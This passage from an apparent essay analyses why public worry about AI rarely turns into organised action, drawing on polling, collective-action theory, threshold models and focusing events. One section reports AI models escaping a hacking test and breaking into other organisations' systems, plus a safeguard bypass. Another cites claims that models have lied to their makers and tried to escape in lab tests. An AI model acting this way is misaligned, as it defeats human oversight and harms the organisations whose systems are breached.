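Polls before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 support this. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy also came first in Pew's polling (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

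In AP-NORC's polls, controlling AI seems as important to people as the cost of living when they judge it alone, but far less important when they have to weigh the two. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Associated Press article *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that two weeks later, about eight in ten registered voters said lowering the cost of living should be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war.

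A voter who agrees with one candidate about AI and the other about rent will choose the second if rent matters more to her, so her opinion on AI has no effect on the result. Politicians know this, so they can ignore a large majority that cares only a little. American voters also have no obvious party to vote for on this issue. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

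Data centres are an exception. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Ortutay and Sanders write that the issue was prominent in major races. People who object to a local data centre have a specific building to oppose, a council to complain to and neighbours who share their objection.

### Why a worried person may stay at home

Low salience can't be the whole explanation, because many people who care deeply about a cause also do nothing for it. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

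Olson's argument is a general account of free riding. A pause would protect everybody, but only the people who campaigned for it would bear the cost. A self-interested person therefore asks what their own participation would add, and joins only if

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *V* is what success is worth to them, *p* is the chance that one more participant makes the difference between failure and success, and *C* is the cost of taking part.

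Suppose a woman values her own life at £2 million and believes that a pause would cut her risk of dying because of AI by ten percentage points. The pause is then worth £200,000 to her. Going to a march would cost her £40 in train fares and lost time. If one extra marcher has a one in a million chance of deciding the matter, going is worth

£200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = £0.20,

which is far less than £40. She would need a chance of at least one in 5,000 to break even. A million people could each be in her position, all willing to pay £40 for a pause many times over, and the march would still be empty.

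Each payment in the potholed road example mended a little of the road, but a march may achieve nothing until it is very large. That makes one person's contribution even harder to see.

Olson concluded that large groups will usually fail to act in their common interest unless somebody forces people to contribute or rewards those who do. A trade union, for instance, may give legal help only to its members. Small groups fail less often. Suppose a new safety rule would cost each of five AI companies £1 billion, and a £10 million lobbying campaign would cut the chance of the rule by five percentage points. The campaign is worth £50 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for it alone. Companies that dislike a rule can therefore organise against it far more easily than millions of people can organise for it.

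Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old campaigner with PauseAI in Berlin, used to leave the problem to others. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that as a computer science student, he thought superintelligence was possible but at least 50 years away. He assumed nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it.

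### Why some people act anyway

Schmidt later gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, a far greater sacrifice than a train fare. Olson's inequality can't explain that decision if the only benefit it includes is a safer world for Schmidt himself.

Political scientists met the same difficulty with voting, since one vote almost never decides a national election and millions of people vote regardless. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968), added a term for the satisfaction of taking part. The condition becomes

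*p* × *V* + *D* > *C*,

where *D* covers a sense of duty and whatever else a person gets from the act itself. If the woman in the example would feel £45 worse for having stayed at home, she goes. Belonging to a group works in the same way, and so does enjoyment, because a march with friends and music can be a good day out. The weakness of this reply is that an observer can always invent a *D* large enough to explain what somebody did. It predicts behaviour only if researchers measure people's sense of duty or belonging separately.

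Concern for other people changes the sum without any such term. Suppose the woman cares about each of 60 million strangers a thousandth as much as she cares about herself. A pause worth £200,000 to each of them is then worth £200 per stranger to her, or £12 billion altogether. A one in a million chance of deciding whether the pause happens is worth £12,000 to her, which is 300 times the cost of going. So even slight altruism can make a march worthwhile, as long as the chance of making a difference is one in a million rather than one in a billion.

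Personal ties also affect who acts. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared volunteers who went to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to register Black voters with applicants who were accepted but withdrew. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), he reported that both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went had more ties to other volunteers. A large movement made of small groups partly avoids Olson's problem, because someone who wouldn't be missed in a crowd of 100,000 will be missed if they are one of eight people who agreed to share a car.

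### How people misjudge one another

Many people would do their share if they thought others would do theirs. In a 2001 laboratory experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked students how much they would pay into a common pot for each amount the others might pay. About half gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing regardless of what others gave. A mistaken belief that others are selfish is enough to stop the first group from cooperating.

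*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Peter Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports such a mistake among nearly 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries. 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but believe that most others don't.

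However, the 69% only told an interviewer they would give money, and nobody collected it. If many of them overstated their generosity, the pessimistic guess may be closer to the share who would actually give.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent survey for AI. It would have to ask people whether they would give money or time to slow AI down, and how many others they think would. The polls described above ask people only about themselves, and mostly about their opinions rather than what they would give. The gap between how many people would help and how many others think would could be smaller than for climate change, because newspapers have so often reported that majorities want slower AI. It could also be larger, because people who rarely discuss AI's dangers have few chances to learn what their neighbours think.

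People may also misrepresent their views in public because they expect disapproval or punishment. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Each person who does it makes the opposing view look stronger, which gives others more reason to keep quiet. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. Citizens had hidden their opposition so well that they didn't know how many others shared it.

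Most Americans who worry about AI have little to fear from admitting it, and 64% tell a pollster that development is too fast. It is more plausible that people inside the industry hide their worry. An engineer who wants a pause may stay silent to protect a job or shares in the company, and take colleagues' silence as disagreement. People who love using AI might also exaggerate their worry if they feel it is expected of them.

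Correcting such errors may take more than giving each person the facts. Suppose ten employees all think a product is unsafe, but each will speak up only if the others do. If a consultant emails each of them privately to say that all ten agree, Anna doesn't know whether Ben got the email, so she can't count on him to speak. If the consultant instead announces it at a meeting, Anna knows that Ben heard it and that he knows she did too. Their agreement is now common knowledge, so each employee can expect the others to speak up. A newspaper poll falls somewhere between the email and the meeting. Its readers learn that many people agree with them, but not whether those people have seen the poll or plan to act.

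### The Hong Kong experiment

Publicising the true level of support may make people who underestimate one another less likely to turn out, though it ought to encourage them. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang found this when they tested a version of the idea in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019).

Hong Kong's democracy movement held a march every year on 1 July. Before the 2016 march, researchers asked more than 1,000 students at a university there whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would. The day before the march, they told a random subset of them how many of their fellow students actually planned to go. Afterwards they asked who had gone.

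Students became less likely to go when they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely to go when they learned that fewer were. The researchers chose at random who received the information, so differences in enthusiasm between the students can't explain the result.

Olson's inequality suggests one reason. Suppose a march needs about 10,000 people to get a minister's attention. Somebody who expects 2,000 has little reason to go, because the march will fail either way. If they expect 9,900, their presence might matter. If they expect 50,000, they can stay at home and still benefit. News of higher turnout therefore encourages people while success looks out of reach, and discourages them once it looks assured. Going to a small march may also be stronger evidence of a person's commitment than going to a large one.

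The Hong Kong students were deciding whether to attend a regular and mostly peaceful event. If the police might have arrested people, the same news could have made the students more willing to go, because large numbers offer safety. For *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022), Anselm Hager and colleagues gave German activists high or low estimates of their own side's turnout before two rival demonstrations. A larger expected crowd made supporters of the left-leaning movement more willing to protest and supporters of the right-leaning one less willing. Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger social motives on the left. Worry about AI spans both American parties, so announcing that a large crowd is expected could attract some supporters and put off others.

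Learning how many others are acting may affect donating differently from marching. In an experiment by Andre and colleagues, American adults who were told how many other Americans were trying to fight global warming gave slightly more to a climate charity than those who weren't told. A donation does some good however many others give, whereas one more marcher may add nothing to a crowd that is already big enough.

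An AI campaign that advertises "two-thirds of Americans agree with us" could thus reassure people that others will handle the problem. The figure would motivate more people to act if the campaign also gave evidence that it still had too few participants. A conditional pledge, which binds a person only if enough others make the same promise, uses this logic.

### What makes AI a harder cause

The harms that worry people most about AI are often abstract. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, according to the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But only 30% of employed people fear that it will make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, TechSpot reported, citing the same pollster. People who expect the harm to fall on others have less reason to spend time campaigning for slower AI.

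Small, concrete costs can influence them more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% named electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Questions about data centres make people think of electricity, so the ranking may exaggerate how much more they worry about electricity than about jobs.

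AI is also useful, and becoming more so every year. In their personal lives, 21% of Americans used it every day in November 2025, up from 14% in April, and 38% never used it, down from 51%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Somebody who relies on a chatbot for homework or letters may feel hypocritical at a protest, or worry about losing the tool. A pause on training more capable models needn't take away the existing ones, but a campaign would have to explain that.

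Using AI doesn't seem to make the worry go away. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, while majorities say AI is advancing too quickly. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). These findings count against the idea that people don't act because a useful product has calmed them, though they don't show that using AI causes fear, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

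Expert disagreement gives people a reason to wait. Christiano warns of a takeover within three years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change at the speed of ordinary institutions, and a person without technical training can't easily judge between them. In research on climate change, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) found that telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming strengthened their belief in the problem and, indirectly, their support for action. Campaigners can't honestly claim such agreement about superintelligence while forecasts differ by decades.

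Finally, many people think nobody can stop AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, yet a majority expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* likewise describes a public that is anxious about AI but sees its spread as almost inevitable.

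A person who is certain of failure sets *p* to zero in Olson's inequality, so no benefit is large enough to justify the train fare. Anything short of certainty has a much weaker effect. If the woman who cares a little about strangers decides there is a nine in ten chance that nothing can stop superintelligence, her £12,000 falls to £1,200, which is still 30 times the cost of the march. Few people do this calculation. Many just feel that the matter is out of their hands, which becomes more likely to be true as more of them stay at home for that reason.

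## How suddenly can a mass of people start to move?

If people stay at home mainly because others do, a few early participants might bring out many more. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out when this happens.

### Granovetter's hundred people

Every person in the model has a participation threshold, which is how many others must already be taking part before that person joins. At that number, the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks. An employee who could lose her job for protesting has a high threshold, a student with a free afternoon has a low one, and someone with a threshold of zero will act even if nobody else has.

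Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, votes and walking out of a boring lecture. Suppose 100 people in a square are deciding whether to march. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 sets off alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one marcher and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are marching. This is a cascade, in which each new group of participants brings in the next.

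If somebody with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the same instigator sets off, but nobody is willing to be the second marcher, so the march ends with one person. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is

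*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

where *r*(*t*) is the share of people taking part at step *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. The march stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd that happens at 1%, because only the instigator has a threshold of 1% or less.

Two publics with almost identical opinions can therefore behave very differently, and a poll can't distinguish them. In the altered crowd, persuading one person to go second would bring out everybody, while persuading 50 of the most reluctant people to join somewhat earlier would change nothing. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from how much people want something on average to how that desire varies among them.

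Granovetter also tried a more realistic crowd, in which most thresholds clustered around an average of 25. As he increased the spread while keeping the average the same, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The wider spread had given slightly more people low thresholds, enough to keep the chain reaction going.

Chance matters too. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city with the even spread of thresholds from 0% to 99%, about half would produce one rioter or none, because they would happen to lack an instigator or anyone willing to go second. An organiser can therefore learn little about a city from one march that fizzles out.

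Repeated attempts improve the odds. If each gathering has a one in ten chance of growing into something large, the chance of at least one success in *n* gatherings is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

or 65% for ten. A campaign that held a march every three months would get ten attempts in 30 months but only four in a year, for a 34% chance. This assumes that a failed march doesn't discourage people from attending the next one.

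Friendship can help or hinder a cascade. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd has. If 48 of 100 people have joined, he stays out. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have joined, and he gives each friend double weight, he counts 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. In Granovetter's simulations, though, adding friendships to the original crowd of 100 usually stopped the cascade near the start, leaving a single rioter.

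The simple model assumes that everyone can see everyone else, that nobody leaves, and that a larger crowd never puts anyone off. The last assumption did not hold for the Hong Kong students, because news of a higher turnout made them less likely to march. If some people lose interest once a march looks big enough without them, a cascade can stall well before it reaches everyone who cares.

### Why revolutions surprise revolutionaries

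Thresholds are invisible until people act on them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In Kuran's model, people gain socially from siding with the stronger party but dislike lying about what they think. Those who privately support the opposition hide it while the opposition looks weak, and switch sides openly when it has grown enough that pretending would be worse for them than honesty.

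In Kuran's model, citizens ignore what they would gain from a revolution because one person has almost no influence on the result. The model therefore avoids Olson's free-rider problem, since people can join for their reputation and self-respect without believing that they will affect the outcome.

Iran is Kuran's best example. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as that December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin also told an audience in Switzerland in early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the revolution in Russia.

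Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe. *Now out of Never* (1991) argues that hidden opposition there could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. In East Germany, Leipzig saw small marches in September 1989. Commonweal recounts that crowds came out in Dresden, Potsdam and other towns on 7 October, and that two days later 70,000 people marched in Leipzig while heavily armed police stood by. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised the 9 October march. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

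The historian Stephen Kotkin gave the crowds much less credit, arguing in *Uncivil Society* that the communist establishment brought down its own system. He called East Germany a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the argument "stridently revisionist". A bank run is a cascade, since each customer withdraws money because others are doing so, but it is most dangerous to a bank already in trouble. The leading AI companies have wealthy investors and a friendly American government, so the same number of marchers might trouble them far less.

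A second difference is that East Germans hid what they thought, while most Americans readily tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. We still don't know how many others people would need to see acting on AI before they joined in. Mass action could therefore still come as a surprise, but publishing another poll with the same majority view probably won't start it.

It is also easy to overestimate how common such surprises are. Kuran noted that a revolution exposes old conflicts, which then make it look inevitable. If a country had just as many silent opponents but nobody willing to join the first protester, historians have no revolution to explain. The events of 1989 show that a mass of people can move within weeks, but not how often this happens.

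Even a very fast mobilisation may not bring a fast decision. In the Philippines in 1986, millions of people filled the streets of Manila and the Marcos government collapsed on the fourth day (Robson, 2019, *The '3.5% rule'*). But in Poland, the decision took much longer. The trade union Solidarity gained ten million members, about a third of the workforce, within months of its founding in 1980, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The communist government cracked down, and the talks that led to partly free elections came only in 1989. Poland's mobilisation time was therefore months, and its decision time was almost nine years.

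### The committed-minority experiment

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) built small online societies, which let them vary the size of a determined minority, as historians can't do with the events of 1989. They recruited 194 people and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random, anonymous pairs. Both partners saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. If the names matched, each partner gained 10 cents. If not, each lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero.

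Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began entering a different one, such as "Mary", and stuck to it whatever their partners typed. The confederates made up less than 25% of the members in five groups and 25% to 31% in the other five.

All five of the larger minorities won over most of their group, and all five of the smaller ones failed. At the end, an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the minority's name in groups where the minority was below 25%, compared with 72% to 100% where it was between 25% and 27%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, or five and six people in a group of 24.

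The researchers explain the jump with a simple rule, that a player types whichever name has come up most often in roughly the last 12 meetings. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. A few players happen to meet several confederates in a short time and switch to the new name. If the minority is small, their next partners mostly use the old name and they switch back. If the minority is large enough, the players who switched meet one another and more confederates, so they keep using the new name and lead others to switch. In simulations of large populations, this happened when the minority made up about 24% of the population.

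In the paper's supplement, Centola and colleagues used simulations to test what happens if people care which name wins. A committed minority could still prevail when everyone else liked the established name twice as much as the new one. When everyone else liked the new name twice as much, a minority of less than 10% was enough. That might encourage campaigners who believe most people already want slower AI, although no human players took part in this test.

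A naming game can show that a minority without money or authority can overturn a habit, but it leaves out most of what makes politics hard. Players were paid as soon as they matched a partner's name, so nobody gained by leaving the effort to others, as people can with a march. No player stood to lose a fortune if the name changed, and nobody could hire lobbyists or call the police. The researchers also supplied the committed minority, whereas a political movement would have to recruit its own. A quarter of American adults is about 66 million people, and finding that many who never waver would be most of the work.

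A convention changes as soon as enough people behave differently, but a law needs a legislature to pass it, and a pause needs companies to obey it. The result may apply better inside an AI company. If engineers avoid mentioning a pause mainly because their colleagues avoid it too, a determined minority might make it an ordinary subject at meetings. Centola and colleagues think the findings may apply to organisations, where people have clear reasons to coordinate with their peers. They also warn that 25% isn't a universal figure.

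### The 3.5% figure

Activists often quote a much smaller number, 3.5% of the population. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, found that no government in a large historical sample had survived once that share took part in a peak event against it.

Commons Library's *Civil Resistance and the 3.5% Rule* describes the data that Chenoweth compiled with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All had what the researchers call maximalist aims, such as overthrowing a government, ending an occupation or winning independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of its peak and had a visible effect on the outcome.

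Chenoweth measured a campaign's size by the number of people at its largest event, usually a mass demonstration, or by the greatest number of fighters if the campaign was armed. This count leaves out people who went only to smaller marches and sympathisers who stayed at home, so a campaign that reached 3.5% of the population usually had many more supporters than that.

Chenoweth put the American equivalent at around 11.5 million people in a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview (*Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change*). The population has grown since then.

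| Country | Approximate population | 3.5% of it | A very large protest for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 million | 12 million | 2 to 4.8 million at the "No Kings" protests against Trump on 14 June 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 69.5 million | 2.4 million | 750,000, by the police estimate, at the London march against the Iraq war in 2003 |

Harvard Kennedy School, which published the estimate for the "No Kings" protests, ranks them among the largest in American history. An American protest over AI would have to be at least two and a half times as big, and a British one about three times the size of the Iraq march.

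One day of street protest may not be enough either. Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette to imagine 11.5 million Americans in sustained mass noncooperation, such as strikes and boycotts, for nine to 18 months. That would take up most or all of a one-year window, but less than half of a four-year one. In Krugman's *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, Chenoweth treats whether protests matter and whether civil resistance matters as slightly different questions.

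The 3.5% rule has exceptions in both directions. Chenoweth (2024) acknowledges in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that Bahrain's 2011–2014 movement failed decisively, even though more than 6% of the population joined it at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth now calls the rule a tendency and thinks momentum, organisation and leadership are probably as important as numbers.

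Those qualities often help to produce a huge crowd, so the crowd may be partly a sign of a strong movement. A campaign that filled the streets through clever advertising might reach 3.5% without the strength that usually goes with it. The campaigns in the sample weren't aiming for the figure, because nobody had published it yet, and Chenoweth says no one knows whether it will hold for campaigns that do aim for it.

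Older campaigns may also be a poor guide to new ones. Commons Library reports that both violent and nonviolent revolutions have succeeded less often in recent years, as governments have adapted. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) finds that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has varied over time.

The rule is even harder to apply to technology policy. A ruler depends on soldiers, officials and business owners, and a huge crowd can persuade them to change sides. The nearest equivalents for an AI company are its engineers, its cloud suppliers and the politicians who protect it, and a crowd might or might not persuade them. A pause would also have to last, with inspectors to enforce it, whereas a dictator's fall is a single event. And a movement of twelve million Americans couldn't dismiss the developers in China.

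In one respect AI policy is easier to change, because an elected president can sign a pause into law and stay in office. A movement might therefore win with far fewer than 3.5% of the population. Chenoweth's data can't show whether this is true, because they include no campaigns for ordinary reforms. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group founded in Britain, still adopted the 3.5% figure for a campaign to change policy in a democracy. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* offers a sympathetic critique of how the group used it.

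### Jedlička's "social singularity"

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people may well rebel against superintelligence before it exists. The East Germans, by contrast, rose against a government they had lived under for 40 years.

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, distinguishes two events that writers on AI usually treat as one. A technological singularity is a sudden break in what AI can do, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. A social singularity is a sudden break in how society behaves, which people bring about because they expect the technological one. The reaction has to become strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so protests and delayed regulations don't qualify by themselves.

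In a bank run, the belief that a sound bank will fail can make it fail. A forecast of superintelligence could have the opposite effect if enough people believed it and stopped superintelligence from being built.

The argument is partly a reply to scenarios of slow decline, especially Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of smaller harms from AI that pile up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that in these scenarios each loss makes the next one worse, and hardly anyone fights back. People have fought back in the past, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

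This is a fair criticism of any forecast that leaves out politics, but the examples show only that people resist. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues did consider a revolt, but assumed that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it.

Jedlička doesn't expect a united public either. Employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", perhaps joined by people who have grown attached to AI companions. People who have lost work or independence could form an opposing bloc. The outcome might vary by region, since the European Union's stronger welfare systems could reduce the harm from job losses, and China's government could control both AI and public debate more tightly.

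Timing is the weakest part of the case. Jedlička writes that these mechanisms "may operate over years or decades" and that their exact timing is hard to predict. If superintelligence is one to four years away, only the fastest reaction would arrive in time. A reaction that took 20 years would come far too late under the AI Futures Project's forecast or Christiano's. It could still matter in the slower world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but after 20 years of false alarms people might no longer believe that superintelligence was close, and that belief is supposed to drive the process. A social singularity looks most likely to succeed if people think superintelligence is near and it is actually somewhat further away.

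Jedlička's partial answer, which resembles Kuran's theory, is that society could look passive for a long time and then erupt without warning. An eruption lasting weeks can follow decades of slow build-up, and worry about AI has already been building for some years. But nobody could schedule such an eruption, so a campaign with a deadline can't rely on one.

The break could also work against people who want restraint. Jedlička lists acceleration among the possible responses to expecting superintelligence. Governments, for instance, have a reason to race for a technology they expect to be decisive. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička gives no probabilities for these outcomes and presents the argument as a way to widen the range of futures that forecasters consider.

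## What could make people organise faster?

Organisers can prepare for a revolt even though they can't choose when it happens. A shocking event might prompt people to act sooner, and a pledge might let them commit together so that nobody has to go first. Unions and campaign groups could bring in their existing members, and software might help strangers agree on a demand.

### How accidents lead to laws

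A focusing event is something sudden and visible, often an accident, that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why such events often don't change the law. In his account, a new law needs a problem that people are paying attention to, a workable proposal, and politicians willing to act. These three things usually develop separately, so experts may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about the problem. When they coincide, campaigners have a short opportunity, which Kingdon called a policy window, before attention moves on.

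Thomas Birkland wrote in *After Disaster* (1997) that the public and politicians learn of a true focusing event at almost the same moment, so the groups that normally dominate the issue have no time to prepare their own version of it. But an accident supplies only attention, and Birkland found that organised experts also matter. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers had proposals to push, and Congress discussed prevention. After hurricanes, which had no such group behind them, Congress mostly discussed relief.

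Congress passed a law quickly after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. It had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, so draft laws already existed. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, less than 17 months after the spill. The act took much longer to have its full effect, because it gave the owners of some older ships until 2015 to comply with its requirement that tankers have double hulls.

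Attention did much less for gun control. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks won 54 votes in the Senate the following April, six short of the 60 it needed. By that autumn the share of Americans who wanted stricter gun laws had fallen from 58% to 49%, according to Gallup, and Congress passed no major gun law until 2022. The problem was widely recognised and a proposal was ready, but many senators had more to fear from a smaller group of gun owners who would vote on that issue alone.

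### What changed after the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a test of its hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a focusing event about losing control of AI.

Some members of Congress reacted within days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. The most powerful models would need a kill switch, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in an emergency such as a loss of control. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and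 up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

Their interest lasted into the autumn. On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for new AI rules at a hearing. This put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, then proposed making developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. In November, 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety, with Moran as one of its three chairs. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, and the announcement cited the break-ins, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Congress has passed neither bill.

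Public opinion barely moved on the one question that allows a clean comparison. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Other comparisons are misleading because they are between different pollsters. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov survey in May thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's 64% in late September doesn't show that worry fell, since the two polls used different samples.

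YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing worry in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. The gap has opened since 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. Those figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A rise over three years can't show what effect the break-ins had. Even a jump in September could have had another cause, because leaders of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown that month, as Ortutay and Sanders note.

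Street protest was small too. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported that about two dozen people attended the rally on 17 September. The same group had marched through the city on 11 July, before the Hugging Face incident became public, but Sloan gave no turnout for that march, so we can't tell from these reports whether turnout rose or fell.

Birkland's account may explain why the incidents had so little effect on the public. They did no visible harm to ordinary people and produced no images comparable to photographs of oil-covered birds after a spill. The companies disclosed many of the facts themselves, so they could offer their own explanation from the start. Political conditions were also unfavourable. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China will gain an advantage, although 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, according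 to Ortutay and Sanders.

It is too early to call the bills a failure. At the pace of the Oil Pollution Act, a law would pass in December 2027. That might be soon enough if superintelligence is four years away, but too late if it is one year away.

Officials can act much faster on a warning that reaches them directly. In June, without a mass movement asking for it, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, and the department lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reported.

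### Whether a clear warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think campaigners shouldn't wait for a disaster. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, explains why they expect clear warnings to come too late or people to ignore them.

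They note that in 2010, people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each new attempt is only slightly more capable than the last, so it seems like old news. And an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop and learn from.

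Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably involve a weaker AI, and they may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Covid-19. Millions died, and experts couldn't rule out a laboratory leak, yet governments didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

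The best reply is that a weak AI can give a relevant warning. The Hugging Face break-in was a small loss of control, and the bill that followed was about that problem. Lieu didn't propose smarter AI as the answer. If several companies improve their models gradually, many systems may be capable enough to cause visible trouble but too weak to overpower humans, and each accident would give campaigners another chance to win support. This reply is less convincing if AI improves very suddenly inside one company, as Yudkowsky has long argued it could, because there might be few accidents before superintelligence.

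Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small disaster could still lead to a ban. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that people in many governments need to be ready before an AI accident happens. Kingdon's theory supports this advice, but the Iraq example is a warning that a government can use a shock to pursue a largely unrelated goal.

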